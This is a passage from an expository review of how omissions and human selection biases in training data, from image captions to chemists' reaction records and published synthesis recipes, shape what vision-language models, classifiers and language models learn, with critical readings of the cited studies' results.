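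Both studies are now dated, and more recent models have different problems with colour. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) again counted words, this time in a public corpus built to resemble the training data of Meta's Llama models. For each object, they measured the gap in frequency between the two colours that appeared with it most often. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the odds of a clear preference for the more frequent colour rose about ninefold with each standard deviation increase in this gap. Yet the gap was a weak predictor overall, scoring 0.62 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The more frequent colour is also often the right one, as with green broccoli, so these results are better evidence that frequency affects models than that it misleads them.

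Models that accept pictures tend to rely too much on objects' typical colours, the opposite of what we would expect from training on books that often leave those colours unsaid. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), models shown pictures of familiar objects with the colour removed often reported the typical colour anyway, but they did not do this with plain shapes, which have no typical colour. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models identified the object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time in pictures that defy common sense.

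However, models do not always give an object's typical colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) asked three models with about 7 billion parameters what colour most strawberries are, along with similar questions about other objects. When the question came with a normal picture, the models were right 84 to 87% of the time. When it came with a picture of a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, they were right only 38 to 47% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture. When asked about the particular object shown, they named its unusual colour correctly more than 80% of the time. The models have learned typical colours but do not reliably distinguish questions about them from questions about the picture.

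Models probably learn some of this knowledge from pictures, without needing captions to state it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, examined the components that turn pictures into numbers for a model to process. One family, DINOv2, learns from pictures alone. A simple classifier using DINOv2's representations of greyscale photographs could pick the object's typical colour out of ten possibilities 46% of the time for the smallest version and 52% for the largest. Always naming the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time.

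Larger models still follow word counts in some kinds of judgement. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the open OLMo models, whose complete training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens is public. The models' judgements of which people or things are more popular matched the number of mentions in the corpus more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially in the larger models. Popularity plausibly differs from colour because many texts state that bananas are yellow, whereas few compare the fame of two minor celebrities, so a model has little besides the number of mentions to go on.

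### What captions leave out

People who caption photographs leave out much more than colour. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note that someone captioning their photograph from a sports ground is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report 37 people standing behind a field. They examined four things that captions tend to omit (position, number, time order and negation) and explained each omission with Grice's maxims, which say that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

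- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat's place an importance it may not have, and leaves open whether the left is the viewer's or the dog's. Most people would write "a cat and a dog".
- **Number.** Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there were six or just a group.
- **Time order.** If a boy has thrown a ball, readers know it will come down. What happened before the photograph may be something the writer does not know.
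- **Negation.** A picture of a cat and a dog also contains no parrots, but nobody would say so without a reason. Negative statements also take longer to understand.

To measure these omissions, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words and phrases such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They checked 100 matches by hand for each collection and kind of word, discarding false matches such as "jeans under $25". In LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web captions, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described position, 1.7% gave a number, 0.2% described time order and 0.1% contained a real negation. By comparison, the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

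These are rough estimates. The search skipped the word "on" because it usually has nothing to do with position, as in "on sale", so it will have missed some captions that did describe where things were. Even 0.1% of two billion is two million captions, so if models failed to learn position from LAION-2B, it was not because the absolute number of examples was small.

Kamath and colleagues then adapted four existing tests. The position test has 412 photographs of two household objects, and the model must choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The counting test has 507 pictures, each showing two to ten objects of one kind. The time-order test has 200 pictures, each with one caption set before an event and one set after it. The negation test has 800 pictures, each with four captions that deny something about an object, and only one of the captions is true. People found all four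 tests trivial, with an estimated score of 100%.

The table compares three kinds of model. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained only on LAION's captions. Molmo, an open model that can write answers, was trained on descriptions whose writers were told to mention counts and positions. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and keeps its training data secret. All figures are percentages from Kamath and colleagues.

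| | Share of LAION-2B captions | OpenCLIP, five sizes | Share of Molmo's training texts | Molmo 7B-D | OpenAI o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 | 26–31 | 2.2 | 88 | 98 | 25 |
| Number | 1.7 | 43–64 | 16.8 | 84 | 88 | 11 |
| Time order | 0.2 | 52–59 | 0.3 | 81 | 97 | 50 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 12–13 | 3.2 | 41 | 65 | 25 |

OpenCLIP did little better than guessing on position and time order. It did best on number, which captions mention most often, but its counting score may be too high because the test's pictures originally came from LAION.

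OpenCLIP scored worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Suppose a picture shows an empty red wooden chair, and a model must choose between four captions: the chair is not red, not wooden, not empty or not blue. Only "not blue" is correct, but a model that ignores "not" will choose one of the others because red, wooden and empty fit the picture. Such a model will score lower on this test as it gets better at recognising what the picture shows.

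The comparison between OpenCLIP and Molmo broadly supports the idea that models fail at what captions omit, but time order is an exception. Descriptions of time order were almost as rare in Molmo's training texts as in LAION, yet Molmo scored 81%. Molmo builds on a language model, whose training text will have included many uses of "before" and "after". Knowledge from that text could have made up for what the captions omit.

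### Whether more of the same data would help

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of scale using 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in number of parameters, number of training captions (80 million, 400 million or two billion) and length of training. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a picture shows, fell steeply as models and data grew, but errors on position and time order did not fall at all. Counting improved so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The largest models still chose the wrong caption about 87% of the time on negation.

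Adding captions translated into English from other languages did not help much either. The resulting model did worse than its English-only counterpart on position, number and time order, and only slightly better on negation. Kamath and colleagues took this to mean that speakers of all languages omit the same things.

Their title claims that scale can't overcome these omissions. The evidence for OpenCLIP is good, though they note that a trend can break at sizes nobody has tried. The result is also to be expected, since a larger set of the same kind of captions omits these facts at the same rate.

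The claim is too strong for models in general. In their own results, increasing LLaVA-1.5, another open model, from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised its position score from 38% to 62%, though its other three scores changed little or fell. Five of the six commercial models they tested, all from 2024, scored above 90% on position. Nobody outside the companies knows what data those models were trained on, so we can't tell whether scale or better data explains their scores. But Qwen2-VL scored 98% with only 7 billion parameters, so a high position score clearly did not require a very large model.

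### Asking people for what they omit

If people leave details out of captions because nobody asked for them, asking should lead them to include more. Kamath and colleagues paid crowdworkers to caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for position, number, time order and negation. Captions containing a negation rose from 2 under the instructions for COCO, a widely used dataset, to 52 under the new instructions. Captions describing time order rose from 2 to 44, those giving position from 8 to 14, and those giving number from 23 to 39.

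People had to be asked specifically for the information they usually left out. The instructions used for Molmo's data, which include questions about counts and positions, produced more of both than the new instructions did, but only one caption about time order. Requiring longer captions was not enough either. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but set a minimum of 50 words, captions mentioned position and number about twice as often but still contained no negation or time order.

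Captions written by a language model had similar gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was told to mention counts and relative positions. Many of its descriptions were wrong, for instance because they reversed left and right. Real negation and time order remained rare, at 1.4% and 0.6%. A developer who trains one model on another's captions may therefore pass on omissions that started with people.

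Kamath and colleagues could not afford to train a new model on captions collected their way, so they further trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, to match the rate that their instructions had produced. The model's score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A control model that received the same amount of training, but with only 6.9% of the examples about counting, reached 50.7%. The difference of 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 pictures, is in the expected direction but small, and it concerns number, the least neglected of the four. Nobody has yet shown that training on captions with more negation produces a model that understands negation.

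### How current models do

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. Their 544 questions are easy for people, and many involve counting objects or working out where things are in a picture. Each question belongs to a group of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts. Getting four attempts at all four variants right was harder, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for 92% of the groups.

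The details that captions omit are also the ones these models most often get wrong. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture caused 31% of the wrong answers. Miscounting caused 23%, although only 9% of the questions were in the counting category. People were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the order was reversed for models. This is consistent with people rarely writing down what they find easy to see.

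These errors could have other explanations, though. Kelly and colleagues did not trace them to training data, and they kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the exam gives little evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. In more than half of the counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Many errors of all kinds involved partly hidden objects. A model that miscounts overlapping keys on a ring is already attempting to count them, and it may fail because it has trouble seeing them rather than because its captions left something out.

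A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, looks more like the influence of text. In these, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone had changed its key condition. Similarly, a model can give an object's typical colour even when the picture is colourless.

The exam offers only suggestive evidence about scale. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna got every attempt right in 21% of the groups about vision, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra did so in 74%. But the two may have learned from different data, and among Google's models the mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Current models have improved much more on position and number than the OpenCLIP trend would have suggested, but these results don't show whether a bigger model trained on the same captions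 would have done as well.

### Why colours may be easier than negation

Kamath and colleagues left colour out of their study because they considered it an easier problem. Colour words are common in captions, even if writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it isn't yellow, and black looks about the same on shoes as on a horse. A model that has learned "yellow" from taxis and "banana" from fruit bowls can combine the two. Words for time order, such as "before", are harder to combine with new subjects because a photograph taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

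Negation is even harder, because "not" has no visual appearance. Another reason is that a model can learn an object's typical colour once, from one clear sentence or many photographs, and then reuse it, but it has to work out what "not red" means for each new picture.

The training task also matters. OpenCLIP learns by matching each picture to its own caption among a batch of others. Suppose one caption reads "a dog on a sofa, not asleep". If no other caption in the batch mentions a dog on a sofa, the model can find the right one without using the last two words, so it gains nothing from learning what "not" means. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) makes a related argument, that failures on negation stem from how models compare pictures with texts and not only from a shortage of examples. If that is right, adding negations to the captions will help only if the training task also penalises the model for ignoring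 them.

Reasoning in words may also help models avoid the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22% on the negation test, slightly below guessing, while o1, which reasons step by step, scored 65%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the same pattern appears in *Humanity's First Exam*. Longer reasoning raised the share of question groups that models got entirely right by about 20 percentage points for things that did not happen or do not exist, but by only 2 points for counting objects. The 20-point figure is uncertain because it comes from just three groups. Still, a difference of this kind makes sense, because a model that has recognised that a chair is red can work out in words that "not red" is false, but it cannot use reasoning to find a key that it failed to see.

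## Crystal growing: training on chemists' choices and on random ones

People who write captions leave out things they can see. A record can also have gaps because nobody tried the alternatives, and even complete notes can't fill those. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They trained some models on experiments that chemists had chosen and others on experiments drawn at random, then compared the models' predictions with laboratory results.

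The experiments aim to grow crystals in which metal and oxygen atoms form a framework around amines, a large family of organic molecules that contain nitrogen. A chemist seals metal compounds, an amine and water in a small pressure vessel and heats it, typically for about a day. The amine influences the shape of the framework, so chemists can find new materials by trying different amines. Many attempts leave only a powder or no solid. An attempt counts as a success if it produces single crystals larger than about 0.01 millimetres, big enough for X-rays to show where the atoms are.

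### A record built on favourites

Journals require chemists to deposit new structures in the Cambridge Structural Database. Jia and colleagues found 5,010 structures of this type there, containing 415 different amines. The 70 most common amines (17% of the amines) appeared in 79% of the structures. Each of these 70 appeared in about 56 structures on average, and each of the others in about 3.

Chemists may have good reasons for their favourite amines, so popularity alone does not prove a bias. The researchers therefore picked 55 amines, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Major suppliers sold all of them in 5-gram amounts, with no significant difference in price. For each amine, students ran about ten reactions with a random acidity (pH) and a random amount of the amine, without knowing which amines were popular. At least one reaction succeeded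 for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and a lower success rate would not explain why chemists prefer the popular amines.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for popular amines, but a modest advantage could not explain 56 structures against 3. A more serious limitation is that the students made only vanadium borates, while the database count covered oxides of many metals. They also used only amines that are easy to buy, so scarcity may still explain why some other amines rarely appear in the database. Jia and colleagues conclude that human influence is the only remaining explanation, but their evidence supports this best for amines that are equally easy to buy.

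Habit also affected how chemists ran the reactions. Over three years, three students in the group had tried 557 times to make vanadium borates, almost always at pH 8, the value used in earlier published work. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, although they worked more often at higher values.

### Two training sets and one test

The students' 557 attempts became the human-chosen training data. These data had a strong selection bias, but much less reporting bias than published papers because the notebooks included failures. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only reactions with the 37 amines that occurred in both sets, which left 467 human-chosen reactions and 370 random ones. The two sets therefore covered the same amines under different reaction conditions, so the comparison does not measure how the skew towards popular amines affects a model.

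The test consisted of 110 new reactions, with ten random recipes for each of 11 amines that were in neither training set. Forty-one of the reactions succeeded. Jia and colleagues tried seven classifiers, simple programs that predicted whether a reaction would succeed, and reported the best one for each training set. Both of these used the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past reactions and predicts the outcome that most of them had.

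The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The models differed more in finding successes, of which the human-data model identified 46% and the random-data model 85%. Seven of the 11 amines produced suitable crystals at least once. The random-data model correctly predicted a success for all seven, but the human-data model did so for only five, so a chemist who relied on it would have missed two materials.

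### What the narrow choices concealed

The clearest example of a concealed variable is pH. Jia and colleagues ranked the variables by how well each separated successes from failures. In the random data, pH was among the top five, but in the human-chosen data it was not in the top 20. The students had recorded the pH, but it hardly varied across the human-chosen reactions, so it could not explain why some worked and others failed.

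More surprisingly, the narrow choice of conditions also seems to have concealed the relevance of some properties of the amines. The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured how much less accurate each model became. They also removed any trace of that feature from the other features, because a model can often work out one property of a molecule from several others. For most features, a larger drop in one model's accuracy went with a larger drop in the other's. But removing any of six features made the random-data model worse without hurting the human-data model. These six features described the polar part of the molecule's surface, its rings, its flexibility and whether it contained an amidine, a group in which one carbon atom is bonded to two nitrogens.

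Although both training sets contained the same amines, these features mattered in only one. Jia and colleagues say that the human selection of reactions had obscured the features' contribution, but they do not trace how. To take an invented example of how this could happen, suppose flexible and rigid amines form crystals equally often at pH 8, but only rigid ones do so at pH 4. Chemists who ran all their reactions at pH 8 would unintentionally hide the effect of flexibility. A model trained on their records could ignore flexibility without any loss of accuracy on those reactions, then make mistakes when someone tried a flexible amine at pH 4.

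The human-data model was only 6 percentage points more accurate than always predicting failure, so it had little accuracy to lose, which may partly explain this result. But that would not explain why removing some other features made the model less accurate when removing these six did not.

### How much of the gap came from the data

The full results in Jia and colleagues' supplement make the comparison look less clear. The table shows results for the two nearest-neighbour classifiers, which based their predictions on two or five similar reactions.

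| Neighbours | Training data | Accuracy | Successes found (of 41) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Human-chosen | 69% | 19 | 12 |
| Two | Random | 71% | 19 | 10 |
| Five | Human-chosen | 51% | 20 | 33 |
| Five | Random | 79% | 35 | 17 |

The published comparison is between the first and last rows, which differ in classifier as well as training data. With two neighbours, the training sets did about equally well. With five, both models predicted success about equally often, but the one trained on random data was right far more often. The human data gave higher accuracy with three of the other five classifiers. Jia and colleagues also chose the best classifiers using the same 110 reactions on which they reported the results, so both winners probably look better than they are.

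The table also casts doubt on the link Jia and colleagues draw between the human-data model's pessimism and people's aversion to losses. They call the model pessimistic because it predicted failure whenever the two winning models disagreed about a test reaction. But with two neighbours, the random-data model predicted success even less often than the human-data model, 29 times compared with 31. The pessimism may instead come from using two neighbours, if the program treated a tie as a failure.

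The test favoured the random data because its recipes came from the same kind of random draw. Jia and colleagues found that the test reactions were closer on average to the random training reactions than to the human-chosen ones. They took this as evidence that random data generalise better, but some of that closeness came from the design of the test. All the new reactions also ran at 90 °C for 24 hours, while the older ones could use other temperatures and times. Jia and colleagues did not report a test on recipes that chemists had chosen. Random recipes are a reasonable test for exploratory work, but a poor guide to how the models would perform in a laboratory that sticks to pH 8.

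A second round of experiments gave more mixed results. Both models predicted the outcomes of 10,000 random recipes for each test amine. They agreed on 81% of the recipes, and the students ran 100 of the rest. For two amines, each model predicted some successes that the other did not. Of the 20 such predictions tested from each model, 16 were right for the human-data model and 12 for the random-data model, and a single amine accounted for the whole difference. For six other amines, only the random-data model predicted extra successes. Of the 60 tested, 26 worked, including at least one for each amine.

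When a disputed recipe fails, the model that predicted failure was right, so the human-data model was right about 58 of the 100 disputed reactions and the random-data model about 42. The random-data model could still be more useful for discovery, since a failed attempt uses up some chemicals and a day in the oven, while a material that nobody tries to make stays unknown. But its 43% success rate for the six amines was not much higher than the 37% for the random recipes in the original test, so trying more random recipes might have done nearly as well.

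In *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, written when the paper came out, the researchers said that models "tended to inherit the biases" of the human data. The pH results support this, because the model could not learn the effect of pH from data in which it barely varied. The evidence that human-chosen data make models worse overall is weaker, because the result depends heavily on which classifier and test are used.

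### Random experiments as a remedy

Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and drawing at random from the rest. Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Chemistry World that they had arguably traded one form of bias for another, because someone still has to choose the probabilities. In their own draw, Jia and colleagues followed earlier chemists in making pH 8 the most likely value, and they left out temperature. A model can't learn what temperature does from reactions run only at 90 °C, or much about pH from reactions run at pH 8.

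Two of the researchers, Joshua Schrier and Alexander Norquist, later agreed in *Rolling the dice again* that random choice is not the best way to build a dataset, "merely" better than relying on people. They had changed how they worked as a result, starting new projects by finding the workable range of each variable and leaving growing good crystals until later. They also used robots to run many more reactions and built software to record experiments in more detail, because in ordinary notebooks chemists "write down less than we observe".

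One alternative to random choice is active learning, in which a program uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. In *In Pursuit of the Exceptional*, Schrier, Norquist and colleagues (2023) explain that active learning can at best reduce the number of experiments to the logarithm of what random sampling needs, which could mean around ten instead of a thousand, but at worst it saves none. They also warn that a program's performance can depend on its first data, which often have sampling biases.

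Robots have helped to show that humidity, which nobody had deliberately varied, affects crystal growth. *Using automated serendipity* (2021) analysed 8,470 attempts over 20 months to grow another type of crystal, lead iodide perovskites, and found that the success rate differed with the humidity of the air. The researchers then added small amounts of water in 1,296 controlled experiments and found that it could either help or hinder growth. The humidity had varied with the weather, and they could discover its effect only because they had humidity readings to compare with the results.

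Random choice is less practical in organic chemistry, where most random combinations of starting materials would not react usefully. Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, try to repair existing data instead. They report that the lack of failed experiments in the data harms yield predictions more than chemists' narrow choices do. Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, also stress the importance of failed experiments.

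Boser and colleagues' method hides some known successes among reactions whose outcomes the program isn't given. A classifier then scores how much each reaction resembles the remaining successes. The researchers treat reactions that score lower than nearly all the hidden successes as presumed failures and add them to the training data. In a test on reactions with known outcomes, 91% of the presumed failures were real failures, and the method found 66% of all the failures.

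The method assumes that reported successes are a representative sample of all successes. The researchers met this condition in their test by randomly choosing which outcomes to hide, but chemists who keep returning to the same amines do not sample at random. The method could label unpopular reagents in such chemists' records as failures because few people have tried them. No one seems to have repeated Jia and colleagues' comparison on another type of crystal. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a recent review, still names selection bias as one of the field's main obstacles.

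### From laboratory tables to language models

The models in Jia and colleagues' study were small classifiers trained on a few hundred rows of numbers, and they had no other way to learn that pH matters. A language model could learn this from texts on other branches of chemistry, but its training data includes fewer of the failures recorded in the notebooks.

Some evidence suggests that language models do not simply repeat a few favourite recipes. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that builds a statistical model of the results and uses it to choose the next experiment. Both approaches searched for good reaction conditions in six datasets where chemists had already measured the outcomes. The language models generally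 tried a wider range of options, and they matched or beat the standard method on five of the datasets. Where good conditions were scarce, both approaches did better than random choice. But chemists had chosen the available options, and the measure of variety does not show whether the models began with the conditions most common in the literature.

Another experiment changed the training data directly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* trained two open language models to propose a material's formula from its elements and desired properties. The test used materials added to a public database after the training data ended. With the size of the training set held constant, the models made more correct proposals when more of the training examples involved a combination of elements that appeared only once. In a separate test on materials from the same period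 as the training data, false proposals also became more common.

Rare examples still helped when the researchers drew 10,000 examples from a fixed set of 5,000 combinations. In the most even version, every combination appeared twice. In the most uneven, 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each, and this version led to more discoveries. A record dominated by favourites may therefore still be useful for discovery if it also contains many cases that somebody tried only once. If the same holds for crystals, the 345 less popular amines could help a model more than their small share of the database suggests.

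## Published recipes and the conditions they leave out

Few laboratories publish notebooks like the ones Jia and colleagues used, so most programs that advise chemists learn from published recipes. Comparing such a program with a popularity baseline, which always predicts the choice reported most often in the literature, can help show whether the program has learned any chemistry. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, made this comparison for the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two ring-shaped pieces of a molecule.

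Besides the palladium, the reaction needs a base and a solvent, and chemists can choose from many of each. The researchers took more than 10,000 published couplings from Reaxys, a commercial database, and sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents into either six or thirteen. They then trained several kinds of neural network to predict, from the two starting molecules, which classes the chemists had used. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

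| Prediction | Guesses allowed | Popularity baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 classes | one | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| Base, 7 classes | three | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Solvent, 6 classes | one | 29.8 | 51.7 |
| Solvent, 6 classes | three | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| Solvent, 13 classes | one | 29.7 | 43.3 |
| Solvent, 13 classes | three | 52.6 | 67.0 |
| Base and solvent together | one | 25.1 | 39.6 |

Beker and colleagues concluded that none of the models did significantly better than the baseline. This is fair for the base, because always guessing carbonates is right in more than three-quarters of cases, but it understates the solvent results. With one guess among six solvent classes, the best model beat the baseline by 22 percentage points, and the standard deviation of its score between rounds of testing was only about 8 points. The researchers also gave rare solvents extra weight when they trained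 some of the networks, which would have made it harder for those networks to match popular choices.

However, accuracy here means agreement with what chemists reported, which may differ from what works best. A network that has learned which solvent chemists usually pick for a certain kind of molecule will beat a baseline that gives every molecule the same answer. It can do this by copying the frequencies in each context, as the ideal predictor described earlier does, without any information about which solvent gives the most product. Chemists also tend to publish series of related molecules made under the same conditions. Since the researchers split the reactions at random, a series could be divided between the training and test data, and the networks may have gained part of their advantage by learning which conditions particular laboratories habitually use.

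A smaller test came closer to measuring what works by comparing yields. The researchers found 316 pairs of reactions that joined the same two molecules under different conditions, with yields more than 10 percentage points apart, and checked how often each method ranked the higher-yield conditions first. The popularity baseline was right 43.7% of the time, and three published programs scored 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3%, where chance would give 50%. So programs that matched chemists' choices fairly often could not reliably pick the better of two recipes that chemists had tried.

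The popular conditions did worse slightly more often than they did better, but this doesn't mean they are generally worse. Chemists have little reason to publish a second recipe for the same product unless it improves on the usual one, so such pairs probably favour the unusual recipe.

### Details that recipes omit

Many inorganic materials come from a simpler kind of recipe, in which a chemist grinds powders together and bakes them. Wenhao Sun helped build a collection of 31,782 such recipes, which programs had extracted from published papers. Sun and David (2024) explain in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* why the collection was less useful for training than they had hoped.

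The team checked 100 of the paragraphs by hand and found that 30 did not give a complete set of starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have worked out the reaction. The team excluded incomplete recipes where it could, but this did not help with details that chemists rarely report. Chemists told Sun and David that some compounds of metals with oxygen and nitrogen are easier to make in winter than in summer, that calcium carbonate can take a different crystal form in a metal container than in a plastic one, and that the way someone grinds the powders can affect a battery material's performance.

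These are anecdotes from private conversations, and nobody has measured how often such details change the result. The one about the seasons is plausible, though, because experiments run by robots showed that humidity affects perovskite crystals once someone had recorded the humidity. If humidity matters and no recipe mentions it, a program trained on the recipes will treat its effects as random variation.

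Even the times and temperatures that recipes do report can mislead. Chemists often leave a reaction in the oven overnight or for 24 hours because it is convenient, so a program trained to predict baking times may learn chemists' schedules rather than how long the reaction needs. One program trained on the collection came within 100 °C of the reported temperature about half the time, and it relied most on the melting points of the starting powders. A similar old rule of thumb ties the baking temperature to those melting points. Chemists who knew the rule would have used it to choose their temperatures, so the program's success does not show that the rule gives the best temperature.

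### The slow route to a superconductor

The collection contains 237 recipes for compounds related to YBCO, a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. About 80% use barium carbonate as the source of barium. The average baking time is 54 hours, and chemists often have to regrind the material and bake it again because the reaction is incomplete.

Barium peroxide works far faster than barium carbonate because it breaks down at about 550 °C, hundreds of degrees lower, which frees the barium to react. In an experiment that Sun took part in, the peroxide produced superconducting YBCO in 25 minutes, about as fast as the oven could heat the sample. Sun and David argue that chemists keep using the carbonate because they copy earlier recipes, and that a program trained on those recipes is unlikely to suggest the peroxide.

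Chemists have a reason to prefer the carbonate. The peroxide is not very stable in air, and around 5% of it turns into carbonate over time, which makes it hard to weigh out the right amount of barium. The 25-minute result also appeared only in 2021, after most of these recipes were published. But a one-page article in a teaching journal had already reported in 2001 that the peroxide cut a student experiment from 12 hours to 4. That article was not in the collection, and it would have been only one recipe against nearly 200. The popularity baseline gives a recipe that works but takes days longer than necessary. A language model may have been trained on both the teaching article and the later experiment, but Sun and David did not test whether a model would suggest the peroxide unprompted.

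### Filling the gaps with typical values

If a recipe omits a detail, a program or a person can try to fill it in from similar recipes. *Text Mining the Literature to Inform Experiments and Rationalize Impurity Phase Formation* (Cruse, Baibakova and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test of this with bismuth ferrite, a material with possible uses in computer memory and solar cells. To make a thin film of it, chemists dissolve bismuth and iron salts, spread the solution on a surface and heat it. Unwanted compounds often also form.

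Two of the researchers read 177 papers and recorded 331 procedures by hand, along with whether each film was pure. The ratio of bismuth to iron was missing from 21% of the papers, the concentration of the solution from 31%, the stirring time from 39% and the stirring temperature from 47%. The researchers then trained decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a film would be pure. The trees did not predict well, but the five features they relied on most included the bismuth ratio, stirring temperature and stirring time, which papers often omit.

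Cruse and colleagues next chose four papers that lacked important details and made nine attempts to reproduce their results. They filled the gaps with the median value from other papers or with other reasonable choices.

| Paper | Missing details | Reported film | Result of the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | stirring temperature | pure | pure |
| Second | stirring temperature, amount of citric acid | pure | pure |
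| Third | concentration | impure | pure in both attempts |
| Fourth | concentration, bismuth ratio, stirring time and temperature | pure | two failures, then three pure films |

The fourth paper shows how much one omitted number can matter. In the first three attempts, the researchers changed only the ratio of bismuth to iron. With 0.9 parts of bismuth to one of iron, the film did not crystallise. Equal parts left an impurity, and 1.05 parts gave a pure film. Specialists add extra bismuth because some of it evaporates in the oven, but the formula has one atom of each metal, so a newcomer reading it would probably use equal parts. This looks like the kind of omission Grice's maxim predicts, since the writers could assume their readers already knew to add extra.

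Typical values reproduced the results of three papers out of four. But about 76% of the procedures in the collection gave pure films, so an attempt with typical values was likely to give a pure film whatever the original paper had reported. The one result the researchers could not reproduce came from the only paper that reported an impurity. Filling a gap with the median is a popularity baseline for a single detail, and it may hide the unusual choice that caused an unusual result.

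All 27 published procedures that used a certain solvent with citric acid, and nothing else, had given pure films. The researchers ran 12 new experiments with that solvent, six with citric acid and six without, under conditions that few papers had explored. One film in each group was impure. The failure with citric acid shows that the combination does not always work under less familiar conditions, though six experiments are too few to estimate how often it fails.

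### What programs and people found in the recipes

Some of the evidence from baked powders is encouraging. Sun and David describe a program that proposes starting materials by looking for similar compounds in the collection. Its first five suggestions included the published set 82% of the time. It also needed fewer guesses than a baseline that always chose the most common ingredients, so it evidently learned more than overall popularity. As with the Suzuki couplings, though, the program was scored on agreement with chemists, and barium peroxide would have counted as a mistake wherever the published recipe used the carbonate.

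People learned more from the exceptions in the same collection. Sun reasoned that a recipe with ordinary ingredients and round numbers, such as 12 hours at 900 °C, had probably worked almost at once, while an awkward recipe suggested that the chemist had struggled and learned something. So he searched for recipes with unusual ingredients and read the original papers.

One was for a compound of strontium, iron, molybdenum and oxygen. Most groups mixed all the ingredients at once, which left strontium molybdate as an impurity. The paper's authors instead combined the strontium and iron first and added the molybdenum afterwards, and this gave a pure product. They did not explain why it worked, but Sun and his colleagues found an explanation in the energies of the reactions:

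- Three grains of powder rarely meet at one point, so reactions probably begin between two ingredients at a time.
- Strontium reacts much more strongly with molybdenum than with iron. If all three are present, the strontium and molybdenum react first and use up 93% of the energy available for the whole process, leaving little to drive the final step.
- Combining strontium with iron first uses only about a quarter of the energy, so most of it remains for the step that forms the desired compound.

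Once the researchers knew what to look for, they found about 20 recipes in the collection that followed the same strategy. Experiments with X-rays and electron microscopes then confirmed that ingredients react in pairs. In a larger test, a robotic laboratory made 35 known oxides both from the usual ingredients and by the new strategy, which often worked better. The explanation is less reliable for sulphides and compounds made only of metals.

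Several of the best ingredients in the robot's experiments did not appear in the collection, so a program that chose only from the listed ingredients could not have suggested them. Sun and David concluded in 2024 that people would probably have to find such mechanisms for the foreseeable future. Their argument applies better to programs trained on tables of recipes than to current language models. The extraction programs took the ingredients and steps from each paper but left out the discussion of why the usual method failed. A language model trained on the full papers could at least have learned from that discussion.

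### Language models that plan syntheses

General-purpose language models can often reproduce published recipes. In Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, seven models received 40 worked examples and then proposed starting materials for 1,000 known reactions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best first guesses, which matched the published set exactly 53.8% of the time. Its first five guesses included the published set in 66.1% of cases, compared with 73% for the best specialised program. Some of these recipes may have been in the models' training data, and the scoring counted any workable alternative as wrong. The test therefore measures how well the models recall common practice and provides little evidence about whether they can improve on it.

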